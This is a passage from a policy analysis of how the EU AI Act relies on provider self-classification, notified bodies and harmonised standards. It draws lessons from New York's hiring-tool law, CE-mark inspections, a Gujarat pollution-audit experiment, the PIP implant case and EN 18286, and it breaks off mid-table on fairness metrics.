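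Some of this confusion should fade. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due by February 2026, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that drafts appeared on 19 May, with examples of systems that qualify for the exemption. The European Commission also tells unsure providers to ask its AI Act service desk or a national authority. This helps providers who have doubts, but the interviewees who gave the wrong reasons may not have had any.

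### A reading test for young children

The decision can be hard, as with a system that assesses reading ability in early education. Its provider told FRA that the system performed a narrow procedural task because it was a small part of a larger system. FRA kept product details confidential, but in a hypothetical version, a seven-year-old reads a passage aloud, the software assigns a reading level from 1 to 5, and a teacher uses the level and classwork to decide which pupils get extra lessons.

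Annex III lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so the provider needs the exemption. The profiling rule probably makes the exemption unavailable, because the software judges a particular child's ability from a recording of that child.

Even if the rule did not apply, the provider's argument would be weak. The Act's recitals list sorting documents and detecting duplicate applications as examples of narrow procedural tasks, and judging how well a child reads is more complex than either. Being a small part of a larger system is also not one of the conditions. A small part can determine the outcome, and a teacher with 30 pupils may well follow the levels the software assigns.

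The provider could redesign the product so that it only transcribes the recording, and the teacher would compare the text with the passage and judge the child's reading. This version has a much better claim to the exemption because transcription is closer to a procedural or preparatory task.

The software could still harm some children. If it often misheard pupils with a strong regional accent or a speech impairment, the teacher would mistake its errors for the pupils' own. The provider ought to test for this before concluding that the software poses no significant risk, but Article 6(3) does not prescribe any test.

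Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the transcription version is high-risk. The version that assigns reading levels should look high-risk to any vendor, and another interviewee from an education provider told FRA that anything involving education and children would always be high-risk. Yet the public entry for either version could give the same short justification, that the system performs a narrow procedural task.

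### Whether a false declaration is costly

The CV company, with a turnover of €5 million, faces a maximum fine of €150,000 for breaking its main duties. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that an authority will ever examine the tool, its expected fine is at most €7,500. Two months of testing and retraining would almost certainly cost more.

An order to withdraw the tool is a bigger threat. If it cost the company a year's turnover, the same 5% chance would mean an expected loss of €250,000. But authorities normally give a provider time to correct a problem before they take a product off the market, so a company that expects this has less reason to spend the money in advance.

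Penalties are also uncertain for a provider that wrongly claims the exemption. Under Article 80, a provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements, or if it fails to correct the system after an authority tells it to. It seems fair not to fine a provider for an honest mistake, especially when the law is unclear. But to fine a provider for the misclassification itself, an authority has to show that the provider was trying to avoid the requirements, and a written assessment full of plausible reasons will make that difficult.

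Lawsuits add some pressure, though discrimination claims add less than physical injury claims. Larger providers have more to lose, since their fines are higher and their customers may ask for evidence. So the threat of punishment probably works best on large companies selling products whose failures are easy to see, and less well on small companies selling hiring tools.

### New York City's hiring law

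New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, shows what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants.

Because the law requires an outside audit, it provides little evidence of whether companies can assess their own products honestly. It is a better test of self-classification, since employers judge for themselves whether their tools are covered. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool counts, for example, if its score carries more weight than any other factor. A European provider similarly judges whether its own system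 materially influences decisions.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents a job applicant should be able to find. Only 18 employers, just under 5%, had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the notice to applicants.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those ignoring the law, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

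Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results also have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not cover them. The law sets no pass mark, but it requires an employer whose tool scores 0.70 to publish that result, which could help a rejected applicant sue. An employer that decides its tool is not covered publishes nothing.

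In *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 16 experts and practitioners working under the law, including auditors. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors, so even a company that accepted the law could be hard to audit.

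The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Operators on the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

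This is fairly damaging to the idea that the chance of a later inspection keeps companies careful. No complaints arrived, and when officials looked, they missed most of what other inspectors found using much the same public information. Checking a technical file on an AI system would be considerably harder than checking whether a website contains an audit report.

The AI Act differs from New York's law in ways that should help. A provider that uses Article 6(3) must register in a database, whereas a New York employer that considers itself exempt leaves no public record. New York's fines are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although they can accumulate daily, while European authorities can order a product off the market. But member states were slow to set these authorities up, and FRA reports that some data protection authorities, which will supervise certain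 high-risk systems, lacked resources for their existing work.

### Self-declared CE marks

Manufacturers have declared their own products safe under European law for decades, so inspections of CE-marked goods ought to be the best evidence of whether self-assessment is reliable. The results are poor but difficult to interpret. When the Commission proposed stronger market surveillance in December 2017, it reported that authorities had found that 32% of the toys they inspected did not meet EU requirements, along with 58% of electronics, 47% of construction products and 40% of personal protective equipment.

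Inspectors tend to choose products they already suspect, so these rates are probably much higher than those for all goods on sale. The rates also include faults in the information given to consumers. A toy with no importer's address on its box may be safe, though it would be harder to trace if it were not.

The figures also do not separate self-declared products from those assessed by an outside body. Makers of gardening gloves and sunglasses can declare their own products safe, but a notified body must examine most equipment that protects against more serious risks. The 40% figure covers both kinds, so some outside assessment evidently did not prevent a high failure rate in that category.

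The International Federation of Inspection Agencies, a trade association of testing companies, bought and tested electrical appliances. It reported dangerous faults in roughly one in six self-declared products, against about one in a hundred that an outside body had certified. The association's members sell certification, so it has an interest in this result. Manufacturers that pay for certification may also be more careful to begin with, so certification may not have caused all of the difference.

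At most, this evidence shows that a self-declared mark cannot guarantee compliance and that inspectors find many failures when they check. It does not provide a failure rate that can be applied to AI.

### Random inspection and a public register

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that these failures call for better inspection. People declare their own income, tax authorities check some of the returns, and few people want an official to fill in every form. FRA similarly holds that self-assessment of AI matters, but works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise in fundamental rights.

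Random inspections would change the CV company's calculation. Suppose an authority inspected one in ten registered systems each year, with a new random selection each time. A tool on sale for five years would have a 41% chance of being inspected at least once, and the average cost of the maximum fine would rise from €7,500 to about €61,000. The company would also know that staying out of the news would not reduce its chance of inspection.

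Registration could help inspectors and outsiders choose further targets. If a vendor advertised that its software "ranks your best candidates" but registered it as performing a preparatory task, a journalist could notice the contradiction. This would be easier if the entry included the provider's reasons, so a government copying the Act should probably keep the summary that the EU removed. The government should also inspect some companies that have registered nothing, since a provider that believes it sells ordinary software would not appear in the register.

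This reply is persuasive if governments pay for the inspections. New York's record gives some reason to doubt that they will, and self-assessment appeals to governments partly because it needs few officials.

It would not be very hard to collect the data that would settle the question. Once the duties apply, an authority could draw 200 self-assessed systems at random, repeat the providers' tests and add tests of its own. If 30 systems failed, the estimated failure rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. Complaints cannot produce such an estimate, because nobody knows how many faulty systems go unreported.

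Inspectors should also compare each file with the developers' own records to see whether a provider knew about a problem missing from the file. A provider that never tested for the problem needs better guidance, while one that found it and left it out needs punishing. To check how providers apply the exemption, two experts could classify a random sample of systems from their full documentation, without knowing the provider's decision. If the experts agreed with each other but not with the provider, the provider would probably be wrong, but if they disagreed with each other, the problem would more likely be in the law.

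That would not show whether outside assessment does better. The Commission could find out by using its power to extend notified-body assessment to one Annex III use at a time, perhaps starting with hiring, and running the same random tests before and after each change. It could also delete an exemption condition in Article 6(3) if it had "concrete and reliable evidence" that this was necessary to protect people. Random tests of this kind would supply that evidence, but the shortened database entries will not.

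## Whether outside assessors are independent, competent and numerous enough

An outside assessor can find faults that a provider missed or hid, but only if it looks for them and is willing to report them. Since the provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, the body has a reason to be lenient.

In most audit markets, the company being audited picks and pays its auditor. The best evidence on what happens when somebody else does so comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

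### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board. Under the original rules, the board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor for false reports.

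*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all thought the audit results were unreliable.

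The researchers and the board ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They kept about half the plants on the old system and moved the others, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
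- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Near the end, the engineers also rechecked some plants on the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low that they looked suspicious.

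| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants on the new one, so the improvement came from the firms' incentives and not just from hiring more honest auditors.

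About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the board's penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

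The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but every auditor on the new system got it at the same time. The researchers estimate a gross cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but warn that both figures are far from definitive.

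Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, credits the experiment with a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the economists' own paper found no clear effect on air pollution.

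### What an AI regulator could copy

AI assessors have the same conflict of interest, and a government could fairly easily copy random assignment and the central fund. For the few systems the AI Office supervises, the Commission already appoints the assessor, but the provider still pays the assessor directly.

Rechecks are harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, the engineers could sample the same chimney as the auditor, and a large, repeated gap between their readings meant somebody had measured badly or lied. Some AI tests allow a similar comparison. If an assessor reports that the face-recognition system for football stadiums wrongly flags 2 spectators in every 10,000, and a second team with new photographs finds 20, the assessor should have to explain the gap. At a match with 50,000 spectators, the higher rate would mean 100 innocent people stopped at the gate instead of 10.

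Accuracy bonuses should probably cover only results that a second team can reproduce. If a regulator cut assessors' pay for disagreeing with one another about judgements, such as whether the remaining risk to people's rights is acceptable, they would learn to write what they expected the others to write.

Random assignment also requires enough assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while a small country might have only one body that understands face recognition, or none. Assessors need more time to understand a complicated AI system than a factory chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where they need time to learn about a client.

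The lesson about price may be the easiest to use, because the only AI expertise a regulator needs is enough to estimate what the required tests cost. If a notified body charges less than that, the regulator should find out which tests it is skipping.

### The PIP breast implants

An assessor with no wish to please its client can still fail if it never examines the product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material described in its documents. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010.

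The implants carried the CE mark. PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body, and TÜV had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It reviewed the quality system and the design file, but did not test the implants or read PIP's business records.

One of the patients was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her implants removed after the French authorities discovered the fraud. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have found out that PIP was using the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

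The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a body with evidence of a possible breach had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. This leaves a gap, because an assessor that looks at very little will rarely come across such evidence.

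As Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain, the Court also confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the device. It left national courts to decide whether those people could sue the body directly, and the national courts have disagreed:

- In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, it did so whether or not PIP had deceived TÜV.
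- In July 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment and dismissed the claims of the distributors and of more than 3,000 other people, as Yeo (2015), in *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*, reports.
- In 2017, the German Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2020 it accepted, in another patient's case, that a notified body could be liable to patients in principle.
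- In 2018, France's highest court set aside the 2015 decision, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent.

Patients with the same implants could therefore get different answers depending on the country and the year. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, but this helps an injured person only if national law makes the body liable.

The AI Act could also leave room for a similar failure. It lets a notified body visit the provider and retest the system, but does not require surprise visits. PIP made a different product from the one in its documents, and a software company can do the same in an afternoon by changing a model after certification. Software is easier to check than silicone, though, because a notified body could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it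 with the fingerprint of the version running at a stadium. A country writing its own rules could make that check compulsory.

### Stricter device rules and longer waits

European lawmakers tightened the rules for medical devices after the scandal. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states helped national authorities examine notified bodies. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation then required every notified body to reapply for designation, visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, and test samples.

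The EU had around 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012. By the end of 2020, member states had designated only 18 under the new regulation. The figures below come from *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), both by Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies.

| End of year | Designated bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
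|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

The applications and certificates are running totals for Team-NB's members, which have most but not all of the market. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that the combined total for medical devices and diagnostic tests rose by only 45% in 2025, after doubling in 2024. Comparing growth in running totals exaggerates the slowdown. For medical devices alone, the members added about 4,800 certificates in 2024 and 4,300 in 2025.

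Manufacturers still wait a long time for certificates. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), carried out for the Commission, surveyed every designated body, with data up to the end of February 2026. The bodies reported how long they usually take to issue a new certificate after signing a contract with the manufacturer.

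| Time to a new certificate | Quality system only | Quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 2% of bodies | 0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| More than 24 months | 4% | 10% |

Manufacturers cause some of the delay, so a shortage of assessors does not explain all of it. Only 14 of the 52 bodies designated for medical devices considered more than half of their applications complete. The most common reasons bodies gave for refusing an application were that the device fell outside their designation (30% of the reasons given) and that the application was incomplete (25%). Lack of resources accounted for about 6%.

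Because of the delays, legislators in 2023 gave manufacturers of existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to get certificates under the new regulation. A government that wants strict outside assessment of AI should expect similar delays if it sets the standard for assessors and the deadline for companies at the same time. These figures don't measure whether the new bodies would catch another case like PIP.

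### The yearly audits of large platforms

Since 2023, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and cannot audit it for more than ten consecutive years. The fee cannot depend on the result, but the company still chooses its auditor.

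The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Google's and Meta's services and KPMG auditing TikTok. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, which specialises in testing AI, audited Wikipedia.

The auditors found that the platforms met many of their duties but also reported breaches, so paying the auditor did not guarantee a clean report. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. That may have been prudent, but it left readers without an independent opinion on some of the most contested questions.

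Researchers had doubts about the auditors before the first reports appeared. In *Taming the Few* (2021), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that a small group of powerful platforms could capture the auditors that depend on them for work. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann expected traditional audit firms to bring their standard methods, and feared that these, along with subcontracting and tight timetables, would displace researchers' more ambitious ways of testing algorithms.

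The platform audits have one clear advantage over the AI Act because outsiders can criticise the auditor as well as the company. They can do so because companies must publish the audit report and explain what they have done about its recommendations, leaving out only confidential and similarly sensitive information. A notified body's certificate for the stadium system goes into the EU database, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish the assessment behind it.

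### The AI Act's rules for assessors

Articles 28 to 31 of the AI Act set out how a testing company becomes a notified body. Each member state names at least one notifying authority, which examines applicants and supervises them afterwards. The authority cannot sell assessments or consultancy, and officials who assessed an application cannot decide on it.

Article 31 requires the notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body and its assessors cannot help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or work as consultants where that would compromise their judgement. For example, a firm that advised the stadium company on its technical file in March could not certify the system in September.

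These are sensible rules, but they allow the assessor to depend on its client for fees. Gujarat's rules also looked strict before the experiment, and auditors under the old system still reported false readings. The AI Act lets an authority restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation, but the authority has to discover the bad work first. Randomly repeating some of a notified body's tests would help the authority find it.

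The body must also have enough staff of its own who understand the relevant kinds of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. If it subcontracts part of the work, it must be able to judge what the subcontractor did. Article 31 does not specifically require experts in fundamental rights, though FRA's interviews suggest that many providers need correcting in this area.

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added Annex XIV, a list of codes that defines what each notified body may assess. AIP codes cover regulated products, AIB codes cover biometric systems, and AIH codes describe the technology. Four examples show how the codes might combine.

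| System | Product or biometric code | Technology code |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at a stadium | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Software that marks tumours on X-rays | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Software that infers callers' emotions from their voices | AIB 0203, emotion recognition | AIH 0202, signals and audio |
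| A medical device in which an AI agent reads patients' records and orders tests | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0301, generative AI, or AIH 0401, emerging technologies |

The codes in Annex XIV should stop a lift inspector from certifying an emotion-recognition system just because the Act covers both. They are less useful for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. "Agentic AI" falls under AIH 0401, along with emerging technologies not covered by other codes. But most current agents run on general-purpose models, which AIH 0301 covers, so it is unclear which code an assessor needs.

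Even a body with code AIH 0401 may have no experience of agents, because it could have qualified with a different new technology. An agent that orders medical tests can fail in ways that a text generator cannot, for instance by ordering the same scan twice because a hospital computer was slow to respond. A manufacturer would do well to ask which agents the body has tested. The Commission should probably add a separate code for agents, which it can do without a new law.

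Annex XIV has no codes for hiring, credit scoring or education, because notified bodies do not assess those systems. If the Commission extended outside assessment to hiring tools, it would have to add a code and wait for bodies to qualify.

### Accreditation, notification and the present supply

Companies that offer AI testing or certification are easy to find, but few, if any, can yet carry out the assessments that the AI Act assigns to notified bodies. Many may be accredited, but the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains that only notified bodies may do this work.

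Germany uses different institutions for the two steps. The national accreditation body assesses and monitors applicants, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, a summary of the government's bill. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, the authorities that already notify assessors under product laws keep that role for their sectors, while the Federal Office for Information Security notifies assessors of high-risk AI systems.

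An accreditation certificate speeds up notification but does not replace it. The Commission and other member states have two weeks to object if the authority relies on a certificate, or two months if the applicant proves its competence in other ways. The applicant can start work only if nobody objects.

A buyer can check a body's status, because *Article 35, EU AI Act* requires the Commission to publish a current list of notified bodies with their identification numbers and permitted activities. A company that advertises itself as an "accredited AI auditor" but is not on that list cannot issue the certificate that the stadium company needs, though it may be a good auditor.

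Probably few or no bodies have been notified under the AI Act itself so far. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Team-NB did not expect the procedures for designating AI assessors to begin until early 2027. The Commission plans guidelines on assessors' competence and the designation procedure, according to a document on IPEX, where EU institutions and national parliaments share documents.

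The bodies most likely to assess high-risk AI systems are those that already assess products, including the 52 that assess medical devices. They know how to audit a quality system and read a technical file, but they will have to find staff who can also test a model for bias, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

### The deadline of January 2028

The European Parliament and Council tried to make designation easier. A body that applies under both a product law and the AI Act can submit one application and go through one examination, if the product law provides for this. A body that already works under several product laws has to apply for AI designation only once.

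Existing product assessors may also temporarily assess AI in the products they cover, provided an authority has already checked their independence, professional competence and staffing against the relevant parts of Article 31. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The article sets a deadline for applying, but under the recital that explains it, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would end in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in medical devices begin. A body that applied on time but was still waiting for a decision might then be unable to assess the X-ray software when its maker needed a certificate. Authorities may well let such a body keep assessing, but the Commission should settle the question before manufacturers sign contracts.

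Team-NB warned of a shortage before the Digital Omnibus became law. It complained that legislators had left almost two years largely unused and then postponed the deadline for medical devices by only one year, to 2 August 2028. If designation started in early 2027, less than two years would remain to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. Late technical standards would make each assessment more complicated. Team-NB expected bottlenecks near the deadline and a "failed implementation of the AI Act" for medical devices and diagnostic tests.

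Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, so they have reason to stress the danger. The final law addressed some of their concerns with the codes, the single application and the temporary power. AI devices already on sale can stay on the market without the new assessment until their design changes significantly, which should spread out demand for assessments.

Even so, the Austrian institute's figures make the warning plausible. About half the bodies take 13 to 18 months to certify a new device together with its maker's quality system. A manufacturer facing that wait would have to sign a contract between February and July 2027 to have a certificate by 2 August 2028, and the first designation procedures may only just have begun by then. Adding AI checks to an existing certificate may take less time, but no body has yet had to do it under the Act.

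A country that copied the Act could avoid much of this by starting the duties a fixed period, perhaps two years, after it had designated enough assessors, instead of setting a calendar date. Companies would be less sure when the duties would begin, and a slow government could delay them indefinitely, so the law would also need a latest start date.

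## Whether the legal requirements can be turned into tests

Even an honest and qualified assessor needs to know what counts as a pass. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but an assessor cannot tell from that phrase alone whether software that finds 92% of tumours is good enough. Lawmakers left such details to technical standards, most of which are still drafts.

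### From a legal phrase to a test

A standard could turn Article 15 into a test for the software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. The committee writing it would choose the measures, such as the share of tumours the software marks and the share of healthy scans it marks by mistake. The committee would specify which scans to use and how many hospitals and makes of X-ray machine they should come from. It would also have to settle how to establish whether a scan really shows a tumour, perhaps from the judgement of two radiologists, or from a biopsy where there is one.

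Finally, it would set a minimum number of scans, because a score of 92% on only 50 tumours would be consistent with a true rate from about 81% to 97%.

Two laboratories that followed these instructions should get similar results, so an assessor could check the provider's figures. Whether 92% is enough is a separate question that depends partly on matters outside the software, such as how many tumours radiologists miss without it and whether they still read every scan themselves.

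The European Commission decides whether a finished standard is good enough to create the presumption of conformity. It described its criteria in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and avoid legal interpretation. Its tests should be reproducible and provide objectively verifiable proof of compliance.

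A committee will struggle to meet all these criteria when the law uses a word like "appropriate". It would be interpreting Article 15 if it required X-ray software to find 95% of tumours, but without a figure each provider would choose its own. Committees will probably supply methods and leave most of the figures to providers. For instance, the title of the draft on the accuracy of image-analysis software includes "evaluation methods" but doesn't mention minimum levels.

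### The standards programme from 2023 to 2026

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21, a joint committee the two organisations had set up in 2021, took on the work. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

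The committee missed the April deadline, and the Commission updated its request in June 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives the new deadline as August 2025, while slides in the files of the Council of the EU give August 2026. Most of the standards were unfinished on both dates.

Normally, anyone can comment on a draft standard through a national standards body during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version. The organisations called this exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote saves time, but a flaw pointed out during the enquiry could remain in a text that providers rely on to show compliance.

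The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Lumenova AI (2025), a software vendor that has since updated its page on the standard, reports that the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 and that the standard was approved on 12 July 2026. The Commission then published the reference in the Official Journal, and the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

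The table lists the main standards for high-risk systems, using the titles in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Main article of the Act | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Harmonised |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | In development |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development |
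| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development |

EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal just under a year after its enquiry began. At that pace, another draft would have to enter enquiry by about mid-December 2026 to be ready when the Annex III duties begin on 2 December 2027, and earlier to give providers time to apply it.

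Until a standard is ready, providers have to describe their own methods in the technical file. The Commission could write common specifications instead. In February 2026 it had no plans to, but it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It might also issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### How EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies already follow the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission considered using it for Article 17 of the AI Act, which would have saved years, but ruled it unsuitable. According to the Commission, the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems.

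Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation manages AI in line with its own objectives, and a risk is an uncertainty that affects them, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to other people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a company's credit-scoring software often refuses recent immigrants who would have repaid. If the banks that buy the software lose little business and few applicants complain, the company could treat this as a minor risk to its own objectives, but the Act requires it to consider how a refusal affects the applicant.

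A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 creates no presumption of conformity. EN 18286 does support one, according to Lumenova AI, for Article 17(1), on the quality management system, and for the first sentence of Article 11(1), on writing and updating the technical file. The presumption therefore covers having procedures and keeping a file, but not the accuracy of the product or the quality of the file's contents.

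ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, helped to write EN 18286 and welcomed it. It says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. That may well happen if the procedures make companies run tests they would otherwise skip. But buyers should still ask for the test results when a company claims conformity with EN 18286.

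Following EN 18286 alone will not let the company selling face recognition to football stadiums avoid assessment by a notified body, because the standard does not cover the requirements for the system itself.

### What a standard can settle

Standards work well for processes, because an assessor can check whether the company followed them. For example, a standard might require someone outside the development team to approve every release, and the assessor could pick ten releases and look for the approvals.

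The logging requirement can also be tested. The standard can list the events a system must record, and a tester can run 100 known cases and compare them with the log. If the tester overrode the system six times and the log shows five overrides, the system fails.

Security tests are also fairly easy to specify. Testers can try a fixed set of attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document, and count how many succeed. These results go out of date faster, since attackers can invent methods the standard doesn't cover. A committee that takes years to revise a standard would do better to standardise how testers choose attacks than to list the attacks.

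The provider also has to judge whether the remaining risk to people's rights is acceptable, which is much harder to standardise. Product standards have always involved some judgement of this kind, since a committee that sets the gap in a machine guard decides how much danger to tolerate. But almost everyone agrees that machines should not injure workers, and a safer guard for one worker rarely harms another. When a welfare office uses AI to look for fraud, catching more fraud can mean investigating more innocent claimants. Engineers have no special expertise in deciding how many innocent people an office may investigate to catch one fraudster.

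Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, concluded that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to decide how to interpret fundamental rights. JTC 21 may partly agree. The only item on the Luxembourg list with fundamental rights in its title is a draft technical report on impact assessment, which cannot create the presumption of conformity because technical reports only provide information.

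Trade unions have a related concern about AI at work. If a standard specified how closely software may monitor warehouse staff, it would settle something that unions and employers normally negotiate. The EESC, a committee of employers, unions and civil society groups that advises the EU, insists in its opinion *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not regulate working conditions or interfere with collective bargaining.

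### Equal precision or equal error rates

Fairness thresholds are disputed partly because two common definitions of fairness usually conflict mathematically when the groups being compared differ in how often the predicted event occurs (the base rate).

Suppose a bank uses software to refuse loans to people it predicts will default. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants. In group A, 200 would default if they got the loan, and in group B, 100 would. The first two columns of figures show software with the same error rates for both groups. It refuses 80% of the people who would default and 10% of those who would repay.

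| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 100 | 100 |
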